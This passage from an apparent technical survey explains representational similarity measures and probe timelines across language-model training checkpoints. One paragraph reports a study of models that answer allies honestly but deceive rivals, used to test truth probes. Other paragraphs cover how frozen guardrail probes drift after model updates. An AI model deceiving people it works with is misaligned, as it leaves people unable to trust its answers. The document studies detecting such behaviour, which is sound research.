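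In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues object that this is too much invariance. An invertible matrix can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, and such changes affect training. In linear models, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that image classifiers with different random starting weights end up with similar directions of greatest variance, which suggests that a direction's variance is informative. Because CCA discards this information, two networks that share only their high-variance directions can get the same score as two that share only their low-variance ones.

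Kornblith and colleagues prefer a measure that is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. These transformations, which include any reordering of the neurons, leave the relative distances between inputs unchanged. Similarity measures give different results mostly because they are invariant to different transformations.

### A linear probe as a special case

When *Y* has a single column of labels, such as true and false, there is only one canonical correlation, and CCA finds the weights *w* that maximize the correlation between *Xw* and the labels. Least-squares regression finds the same direction, because the best-fitting line for any direction leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the labels' variance unexplained, so minimizing the squared error also maximizes ρ². The squared canonical correlation therefore equals the regression's *R*².

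With two classes, this direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, *w* ∝ *S*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀), where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the class means and *S* is the within-class covariance. Like logistic regression, the discriminant corrects the difference of means for noise shared across activations.

The canonical correlation also has a simple relation to how well the probe separates the classes. Let half the labels be +1 and half −1, and let *D* be the distance between the class means along *w*, in within-class standard deviations. The projected activations have variance 1 within each class and means at +*D*/2 and −*D*/2, so their total variance is 1 + *D*²/4 and their covariance with the labels is *D*/2. Therefore

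*R*² = (*D*/2)² / (1 + *D*²/4) = *D*² / (4 + *D*²).

If both classes are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(*D*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Distance *D* | Canonical correlation | *R*² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | above 0.9999 |

A canonical correlation of 0.71 with a balanced label corresponds to a good probe. The correlation also keeps rising after the probe's AUROC levels off near 1, so it can be used to track further separation between the classes at later checkpoints.

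The single column can contain a network's own outputs instead of human labels. Raghu and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier's score for one image category with the activations at each of its layers. The score for fire trucks became readable at earlier layers than the scores for dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had nearly identical curves of correlation across layers.

Comparing two checkpoints amounts to running many such regressions. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the *R*² from predicting the whitened version of one representation from the other. This average weights every whitened direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. In a layer of 5,120 activations, as in Olmo 3 32B, gaining or losing one direction therefore changes the mean squared correlation by at most 1/5,120, or about 0.0002, even if a probe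 can use that direction to separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

### Too few inputs

Two unrelated sets of random numbers can also get a high CCA score. Suppose two matrices contain independent Gaussian noise and each has *q* columns. After centring, a column of *n* numbers can vary in *n* − 1 dimensions, and the other matrix's columns span *q* of them. Regressing the column on the other matrix therefore explains *q*/(*n* − 1) of its variance on average, which is also the expected mean squared canonical correlation.

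For *q* = 1,000, the chance level is 0.5 with 2,000 inputs and 0.1 with 10,000. The 5,120 activations of Olmo 3 32B require about 51,200 inputs for a chance level of 0.1. The largest canonical correlation is even more misleading, at about 0.6 between random matrices whose mean squared correlation is 0.1. Tokens from the same passage also tend to have similar activations, so 50,000 tokens from a few long documents lower the chance level less than 50,000 from separate documents.

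The score contains no information when *n* ≤ *q*. The columns of one matrix can then reproduce every column of the other exactly, for the same reason that a probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labels on 1,000 statements, so every canonical correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure with CCA's invariance can avoid this. If two matrices each have *n* linearly independent rows, some invertible matrix turns one into the other, so the measure must score them as identical.

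The chance level depends on both *n* and *q*, so comparing scores from different studies is risky. A score of 0.6 from 2,000 inputs may be weaker evidence of similarity than a score of 0.3 from 50,000.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the version that Raghu and colleagues proposed, begins by discarding directions with little variance. It finds each matrix's principal components, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance, and keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the total. CCA on the reduced matrices *X̃* and *Ỹ* then gives

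SVCCA(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ ρᵢ(*X̃*, *Ỹ*),

where *m* is the smaller of the two numbers of components kept. The reduction lowers *q*, and with it the chance level. It also gives up CCA's full invariance, since stretching a direction can change which components survive.

Raghu and colleagues regarded most low-variance directions as noise. To support this view, they took a network that classified small images and restricted a 512-neuron layer to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest. Without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as before.

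Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but gives them different weights:

PWCCA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|.

Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*th canonical weighted sum of *X*, scaled to length 1, and *x*ⱼ is the *j*th column of *X*. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original activations. Morcos and colleagues argue for this weighting using training runs in which many canonical correlations with the final network kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They concluded that the late-changing directions were probably noise. In a synthetic test with known shared and unshared dimensions, the plain mean of the correlations fell sharply as they added unshared dimensions, while PWCCA changed much less.

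PWCCA takes its weights only from *X*, so swapping the two checkpoints can change the score. A study that uses it should report which checkpoint supplied the weights, or average the scores from both orders.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between inputs. For each representation, it takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which produces an *n* × *n* matrix of similarities. The score is high if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both representations. With centred activations, linear CKA is

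CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices and counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, show that CKA and CCA both add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of the two representations. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components. If a component has ten times the standard deviation of another in both networks, its overlap counts 10,000 times as much.

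Some versions of CKA replace the dot product with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which makes similarity fall off with distance, so that nearby inputs matter more. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for another version, CKNNA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both representations.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how close one representation can get to the other by rotation and reflection alone. Its squared value is

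min over *Q* of ‖*Y* − *XQ*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖\*,

where *Q* is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices to ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1 first, and the squared distance then runs from 0 for matrices that match after rotation to 2 for matrices with nothing in common. According to Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 30 such measures, the unsquared distance also satisfies the mathematical requirements of a metric, which CCA and CKA scores do not.

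The two-activation model shows how much these measures can differ. In each row below, *s*, *t* and *u* are uncorrelated signals of equal variance, SVCCA keeps 99% of the variance, and the last column gives the squared distance after scaling.

| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *t* | *s* + *t*, *s* − *t* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
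| 10*s*, *t* | *s*, *t* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 10*s*, *t* | 10*s*, *u* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| *s*, 10*t* | *s*, 10*u* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |

A rotation affects none of the five measures. When training shrinks *s* to a tenth of its size, only CKA and Procrustes distance detect the change. When training replaces the small signal *t* with *u*, half the directions are new, yet SVCCA gives a perfect score and CKA differs from 1 by only 0.0001. Mean CCA is 0.5 whether the checkpoints share the large signal or the small one.

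All of these scores are valid. Whether the checkpoints in the third row count as nearly identical or half different depends on whether the model uses the low-variance signal, and the activations alone don't show whether it does.

### Testing the measures against known differences

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing a similarity measure by how often it matches a layer in one network to the same layer in another network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Across ten image classifiers, linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. The versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA succeeded between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine layers.

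This result contributed to CKA's popularity, but it did not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, using 75,804 tokens. The versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA identified the right layer in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the measure and on where in the layer the researchers took the activations. Linear CKA did so in 74% to 96%. The results may differ because layers in the image classifiers vary in width, so CCA's chance level varies between them, whereas all the layers of these transformers are equally wide.

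The layer-matching test also assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that we should instead judge a measure by whether it responds to changes that affect a network's function (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the same model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than even large changes in depth. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of another model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes distance could do so once layers were four or five apart.

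To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between models trained from two different seeds. They also measured how much each deletion lowered a linear probe's accuracy, initially 80%, at classifying whether film reviews were positive.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
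|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA gave no clear signal until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance accuracy (50%). Deleting the smallest 55% of the components lowered the probe's accuracy by five points, which is evidence against the assumption that low-variance directions are only noise.

The distance between seeds is a strict threshold for studies of training, because successive checkpoints come from the same run and a difference much smaller than that between seeds could still be real. But CKA is insensitive to small components whatever the threshold. If CKA stays near 1 throughout a stage of training, the largest directions have stayed in place, though the smaller ones may have changed.

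Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a benchmark. They took the best-performing model in a set as the reference and measured whether models that differed more from it in accuracy also differed more from it in representation. The figures below are rank correlations for the language models, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
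|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual test sentences (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
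| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance is the best measure only on the antonym test, but it is close to the best on every other test, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a neglected baseline. Its average is 0.580, modestly higher than 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

The HANS result complicates the case against PWCCA. HANS contains sentences that mislead models relying on superficial cues. The fine-tuned models' accuracy on it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, although they performed similarly on ordinary test data. Some differences between seeds therefore matter, and PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds partly reflects real differences between the models. All three measures detected some of these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone.

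The last two rows matter more for safety research. No measure came close to predicting how models would differ on the antonym and number tests, and the results for image classifiers on distorted images were similarly poor. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied less there than on HANS. Even so, researchers can't assume that two models with similar activations on ordinary text will behave alike on unusual inputs, where many alignment failures would show up.

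### Outliers and small samples in CKA

CKA is still defined when there are fewer inputs than activations, but it also has a chance level. For independent Gaussian matrices with *n* rows (inputs) and *q* columns (activations), linear CKA is about *q*/(*n* + *q*). With *q* = 1,000, this is 0.91 for 100 inputs, 0.33 for 2,000 and 0.09 for 10,000. Real activations usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version, which corrects for the chance level and can range from −1 to 1.

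The number of inputs needed for a stable CKA score depends on the kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between image models on growing subsets of ImageNet. Most versions stabilized by 10 images per category, or 10,000 in total, but an RBF kernel that emphasizes very close neighbours needed more. This stability applies only to the kind of input tested. A language model's checkpoints could score as very similar on encyclopedia text and quite different on harmful requests.

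Outliers cause a separate problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* cites work by Davari and colleagues in which shifting a subset of the inputs changed CKA substantially, and deliberate manipulation could raise or lower the score without changing what the network does. Suppose 10,000 inputs have activations of equal length, spread evenly over 100 directions, and are compared with an identical copy. If a single input in the copy is moved further and further from the rest, it dominates the copy's similarity matrix, and CKA falls from 1 towards 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs still match exactly.

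Normalized Procrustes distance fails in the same way, and its squared value rises from 0 to about 1.98. Mean CCA barely changes, because the moved input affects at most one direction out of *q*. If a CKA curve jumps at some checkpoint, it is therefore worth recomputing without the few inputs that have the largest activations.

### Missing neurons and noisy training data

Similarity scores are too high when there are too few inputs and too low when there are too few neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studies the effect of having too few neurons in comparisons between artificial networks and brains, where neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells. It covers CKA and a version of CCA limited to the ten largest components on each side.

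The scores fall because a small sample of neurons distorts the principal components. A component with much more variance than the rest is still estimated almost correctly. If a component's variance is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, its estimate mixes with all the other components and has almost no overlap with the true one. Kang and colleagues derived formulas for the resulting loss of similarity and confirmed them on activations from an image classifier. In recordings from primate visual cortex, they found that modest numbers of neurons can lead to severe underestimates of similarity.

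Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem because they can read every activation, but it returns if they keep only a random selection or projection of the activations to save memory. A smaller *q* lowers the chance level, but the selection also lowers the genuine similarity. Kang and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the variances of the components fall off as a power law, estimating the rate from the data, and inferring the overlaps that a full recording would have shown. This method recovers only the leading components, because the sample contains too little information about the rest.

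Similarity also depends on the data that the networks learned from. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy datasets from the same source. For a simple two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The correlation is

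SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

At SNR = 1, the correlation rises from 0.05 at α = 0.1 to 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero as α approaches 1, then rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 10. It reaches zero where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. More training data can therefore make two networks less similar. Umar and Laio also found a minimum near this point in nonlinear networks and on real classification tasks, and they found that networks that generalized better were not always more similar.

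Umar and Laio measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbours in one network predict its neighbours in the other, arguing that CKA and SVCCA capture only linear correspondences. Their networks were also small and trained to convergence, so their formula makes no specific predictions about language model checkpoints. It does give a reason to interpret low similarity between separate training runs carefully, because noise in the data may cause it even when both networks are learning the same task.

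### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that each input's activations from one checkpoint are paired with a different input's activations from the other, and then recompute the score. Shuffling destroys any real relationship but preserves the widths and variances of both matrices, so the new score shows the chance level for that dataset. Two more baselines help to judge whether a difference is large. An untrained network shows how much similarity the architecture alone produces, and a second training run with another seed shows how much difference arises by chance, though few developers of large language models publish a second run.

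A stronger check is to find the weights *w* and *v* on half of the inputs and compute the correlations on the other half. Unrelated representations then have an average correlation of about zero, however few inputs there are. But if *n* is only slightly larger than *q*, the weights will be poor estimates and the held-out correlations will understate real similarity.

Reducing both matrices to their leading principal components before applying CCA makes the weights more reliable. Keeping the same number of components at every checkpoint is better than using SVCCA's 99% rule, which can change the number during training. If the rule keeps 200 components at one pair of checkpoints and 800 at another, the chance level with 10,000 inputs rises from 0.02 to 0.08, so the similarity curve can rise even when the real similarity has not changed. Either reduction can also remove a low-variance direction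 that matters, so the researcher should check that a probe for the property of interest still works on the reduced activations.

Another option is ridge CCA, which penalizes large weights. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, increasing the penalty turns CCA gradually into linear CKA. They advise against ridge CCA for exploratory work because the researcher must choose the size of the penalty, which partly determines what "similar" means.

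Reporting several measures is more informative than reporting one. If CKA falls while held-out CCA stays near 1, training has mostly rescaled existing directions. If CKA stays near 1 while CCA falls, the changes are in directions with little variance. If both fall, the cause may be outliers rather than a reorganization of the network, so it is worth checking for them first.

Comparing the checkpoints' outputs provides a further check on the similarity scores. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final readout accounts for the whole difference. But models with very different representations can produce the same outputs. A drop in similarity is therefore most useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine with probes and behavioural tests.

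## Building a timeline from training checkpoints

Researchers build a timeline by applying the same measurement to many checkpoints from one training run. The four main protocols measure different things and can give opposite results on the same checkpoints.

### Four protocols

In the first protocol, the researcher runs the same labelled inputs through each checkpoint, fits a new probe to the activations and scores it on held-out inputs. This tests whether a linear classifier can recover the property at that point in training, whichever direction encodes it.

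The probe should use the same layer, token position, number of training examples and penalty on large weights at every checkpoint. However, the same penalty has less effect if activations grow during training. If every activation grows tenfold, weights a tenth as large give the same predictions, so a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times weaker. The probe's score can then change even though the property is no easier to read. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation at that checkpoint avoids this problem.

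The second protocol is to fit a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged, or "frozen", to others. Applying a probe from the last checkpoint to earlier ones shows when the model began to encode the property in its final form, while applying one from an early checkpoint to later ones shows how long the early encoding lasted.

The third protocol compares the directions of probes from different checkpoints, usually by cosine similarity. The fourth uses no labels and measures how similar each checkpoint's activations are to those of the last, using CCA or CKA.

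| Protocol | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Can a linear classifier read the property at this checkpoint? | Successive probes may rely on different features |
| Frozen probe | Does the model still encode the property in the same way? | A harmless change of coordinates looks like a loss |
| Cosine between probes | Has the direction moved? | Dimensions that barely vary can dominate the result |
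| CCA or CKA with the last checkpoint | How much of the representation has reached its final form? | A single property hardly affects the score |

### Two worked examples

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated activations of equal variance. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the other 999 are unrelated to truth. A probe that uses only the first activation classifies every statement correctly.

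Further training rotates the space by 90 degrees, so that the second activation encodes truth and the first encodes whatever the second used to. The frozen probe still uses the first activation, so its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. A refitted probe uses the second activation, so its AUROC stays at 1. CCA and CKA also stay at 1, because rotation affects neither. If the next layer's weights rotated to match, the model's outputs would not change.

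Suppose instead that training replaces the first activation with noise and leaves the other 999 alone. Probes can no longer recover truth from this layer. But 999 of the canonical correlations are still 1 and only one is about 0, so their mean is 0.999, and the drop would be too small to see on a graph of mean CCA over training.

The table adds two more cases and assumes enough inputs for CCA's chance level to be negligible.

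| Change between checkpoints | Refitted AUROC | Frozen AUROC | Cosine between the two probes | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth rotates onto the second activation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise replaces the truth activation | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Noise replaces the other 999 activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The truth activation shifts up by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

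A cosine of about 0 doesn't show whether the encoding of truth has moved or disappeared. In the third row, CCA suggests that training has rebuilt the layer, although the encoding of truth is unchanged. The measures in the last row don't change, but the frozen probe's accuracy falls to 50% because a uniform shift in the scores affects accuracy but not AUROC.

Smaller rotations lower a frozen probe's AUROC much less. Suppose the class means are four standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in every direction. After a rotation by an angle θ, the frozen probe retains a fraction cos θ of that separation. Its AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.993 at 30 degrees, 0.92 at 60 and 0.69 at 80. The direction of a well-separated property can therefore rotate a long way before a frozen probe's AUROC falls much.

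### Carrying a probe between checkpoints

Refitting a probe can correct for any invertible affine change in the activations, not just rotation. In such a change, each activation vector *h* becomes *Th* + *c*, where *T* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a constant vector. If the original probe's score was *w* · *h* + *b*, a new probe with weights *w*′ = (*T*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* and constant *b* − *w*′ · *c* gives every input the same score as before. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, at the final readout, equivalent computations differ by affine changes of coordinates, which is a reason to use probes that can adapt to them.

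A frozen probe can't adapt, so a fall in its score could have several causes. The mildest is a shift in the mean activation. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that refitting after a model update changed AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, although the frozen probe's false-positive rate had moved away from its target. Correcting only the mean gave about 76% of the improvement from re-estimating both the mean and the spread of the activations. In such a case, a timeline of frozen-probe accuracy could show a collapse even though AUROC had hardly changed.

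Sometimes AUROC falls too. The same paper cites work by Duan on 42 cases, in which retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC the frozen probe had lost. Most of the information was still linearly readable, but along a different direction.

To test for this without labels, a researcher can run the same text through both checkpoints, fit an affine map that predicts the old activations from the new ones, and apply the old probe to the predictions. The map can't create a property that the new activations lack, because its output is a linear function of them. It will overfit unless there are more inputs than activation dimensions.

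*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used this method to restore the performance of probes that had stopped working during continued training, and it succeeded in all nine cases. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or shearing the space along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. But the more flexible map isn't always better. *Operating-Point Failure* found that a rotation (Procrustes) corrected false-positive rates better than the paired alignment map in at least five of seven pairs of models.

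Leask and Al Moubayed similarly found that fine-tuning can change the structure of a model's representations less than other methods suggest. They rewrote a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 of the model's own activations. This makes the probe insensitive to affine changes, presumably because a researcher can recompute those activations in the fine-tuned model. In some cases, probes trained on the base model did poorly on fine-tuned models partly because fine-tuning had applied a simple transformation to part of the space.

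Frozen probes often still work after large changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's written-out reasoning. The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

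In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left the frozen probes with 82% to 86% of the class separation. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was into dimensions along which the prompts barely vary. The rotation was not specific to harmfulness, since directions that Tsatsos built from 38 labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in these models. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

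How well a probe carries over also depends on the token position. Laubrock found that probes from base models carried over to post-trained models at the positions of the text itself, but less well at the last position, where the answer forms. The shortfall at the last position grew with depth, and for judgments of who had written a text it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations of class separation in the upper third of the network. Probes fitted and tested on the same model still worked at the last position, though in four of six model families they did less well on at least one set of texts after post-training. A frozen probe at the last position can therefore suggest a much larger loss than one a few tokens earlier.

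Refitting has its own weakness, because two probes can score equally well on validation data while relying on different features. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that tended to answer an ally honestly and deceive a rival, under 15 wordings of the instructions. It fitted truth probes on the ally trials and tested them on the rival trials. For one wording, a refitted probe and a frozen probe from another wording both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

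An AUROC of 0.080 means that the refitted probe ranked nearly all pairs in the wrong order. In honest trials, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe may learn to detect either one. The two differ only when the model deceives. But the frozen approach failed on a different task in the same work, where the transferred directions scored as low as 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

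The comparison was between prompts, but the problem applies equally to checkpoints, so it is best to report curves for both the frozen and the refitted probe. If the refitted probe still works and the frozen one fails, the affine map can show whether the coordinates have moved. If both fail, the property has probably become unreadable at that layer and position. If the frozen probe still works but the refitted one fails on new data, the fitting data is probably the cause.

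*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared frozen and refitted probes across OLMo 2 7B's post-training stages. The model reads a list of several entities, each assigned a task, and must then name one entity's task. The frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from the refitted probe's, so a timeline based on either alone would have been incomplete.

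### Comparing probe directions

The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors treats every dimension equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two activations have variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The second activation varies so little that both probes depend almost entirely on the first, and their scores are nearly the same for every input. Yet the cosine between their weights is −0.98, which would suggest that they do opposite things.

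The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by using the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ:

cos_Σ(*w*, *v*) = *w*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is +0.98 in the example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used it to compare truth probes in a model whose activation vectors had 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions of variation. This correlation explained 98% of the variance in how well probes carried over between types of statement, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

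Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested the measure on 24 datasets and three models. They calculated the cosine between each probe and a reference probe trained on the new dataset, then checked how well it predicted the first probe's AUROC on that dataset. The table gives the share of variance explained (*R*²).

| Model and domain | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
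|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

They also explain why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the distance between the class means along the old probe's direction, in within-class standard deviations, and let *z* be the largest distance that any direction achieves. With balanced classes and the best direction as the reference, their formula is equivalent to

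cos_Σ = [*s* / √(4 + *s*²)] / [*z* / √(4 + *z*²)].

Each bracket is the canonical correlation between a probe's scores and the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the old probe's correlation with the labels divided by the highest correlation a linear probe can achieve. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the old probe's AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2). The cosine and the AUROC are both S-shaped functions of *s*, and when *z* is large their curvatures nearly cancel, so plotting one against the other gives an almost straight line.

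Ying and colleagues compared datasets within one model, but the same algebra applies to a probe carried between checkpoints if Σ and the reference probe both come from the later checkpoint. However, *z* exceeded 20 in all their language model data, whereas a property that is just becoming readable has a small *z*. At *z* = 1, a frozen probe identical to the reference has a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 but an AUROC of only 0.76. In simulations with *z* between 0.1 and 2, *R*² fell to 0.67. Near an onset, researchers should therefore report AUROC alongside the cosine, because two probes can agree and both classify poorly.

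The type of probe also matters. *R*² on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes as the reference. With the within-class covariance instead of the full covariance, it was 0.83 on the same data and 0.84 in simulations with unbalanced classes.

### From a curve to an onset date

Suppose a refitted probe's AUROC is 0.62 at step 256, 0.81 at step 1,000, 0.91 at step 4,000, 0.96 at step 16,000 and 0.97 at the end of training. The onset is step 1,000 with a threshold of 0.8, step 4,000 with 0.9, and step 16,000 with 0.95. One can instead date the onset to the point where the score has covered half the distance from chance to its final value. This makes it easier to compare properties with different ceilings, but it assigns an onset even to a property whose AUROC rises only from 0.50 to 0.54.

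The threshold should be set against the right baseline. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes chose among 25 possible tasks, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time. But a probe that only detected which six tasks appeared in the prompt, without matching them to entities, would be right 16.7% of the time. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, probe accuracy ended at or barely above 16.7%. This doesn't show that these models learned which task belongs to which entity, even though the accuracy is well above 4%.

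Noise can also produce a false onset. With 50 true and 50 false test statements, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.058, so it exceeds 0.6 about 4% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints with independent errors, it would exceed 0.6 at least once 58% of the time. The definition of onset therefore requires the score to stay above the threshold. Under this rule, however, one chance dip late in training can delay the measured onset by thousands of steps. Testing on more statements reduces both problems, since the standard error falls to 0.018 with 1,000 statements.

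The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a timeline can date a change. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step. If a score first passes the threshold at step 1,000, it crossed somewhere between steps 512 and 1,000. If two properties both cross in that interval, their order is unknown. Studies that skip checkpoints have wider gaps. Xun's probes scored at least 0.99 at step 1,000, the first checkpoint in that study, so the results show only that the property was readable by then.

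A trend is also hard to establish from only a few checkpoints. If *m* scores were in random order, the probability that they would rise at every step or fall at every step is 2/*m*!. This is 8% for four checkpoints, 1.7% for five and 0.04% for seven. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a rise at every step across seven checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B.

The choice of layer can determine whether a property has an onset at all. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, a probe on the final layer of Pythia-1.4B was about 38% accurate at the end of training, while a probe on the best layer was about 70% accurate. With a 50% threshold, the property has an onset at the best layer but not at the final one.

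Choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint makes the problem worse because it inflates the score. Suppose a model has 24 layers, none of which encodes the property, and the test set has 100 statements. If errors were independent between layers, the best of the 24 AUROCs would average about 0.61. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the inflation is smaller. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their own earlier results because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

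Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias, but the choice may still be unstable. Tsatsos held out one group of prompts at a time and selected a layer using the rest. The chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher can fix the layer before looking at the curves, or report the onset at several layers and treat the spread as part of the uncertainty.

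The training run's random seed is the hardest source of variation to deal with. Resampling the test statements shows how much the onset depends on which statements the researcher used, but not how much it would differ if the developer trained the model again with a different seed.

### Which layers settle first

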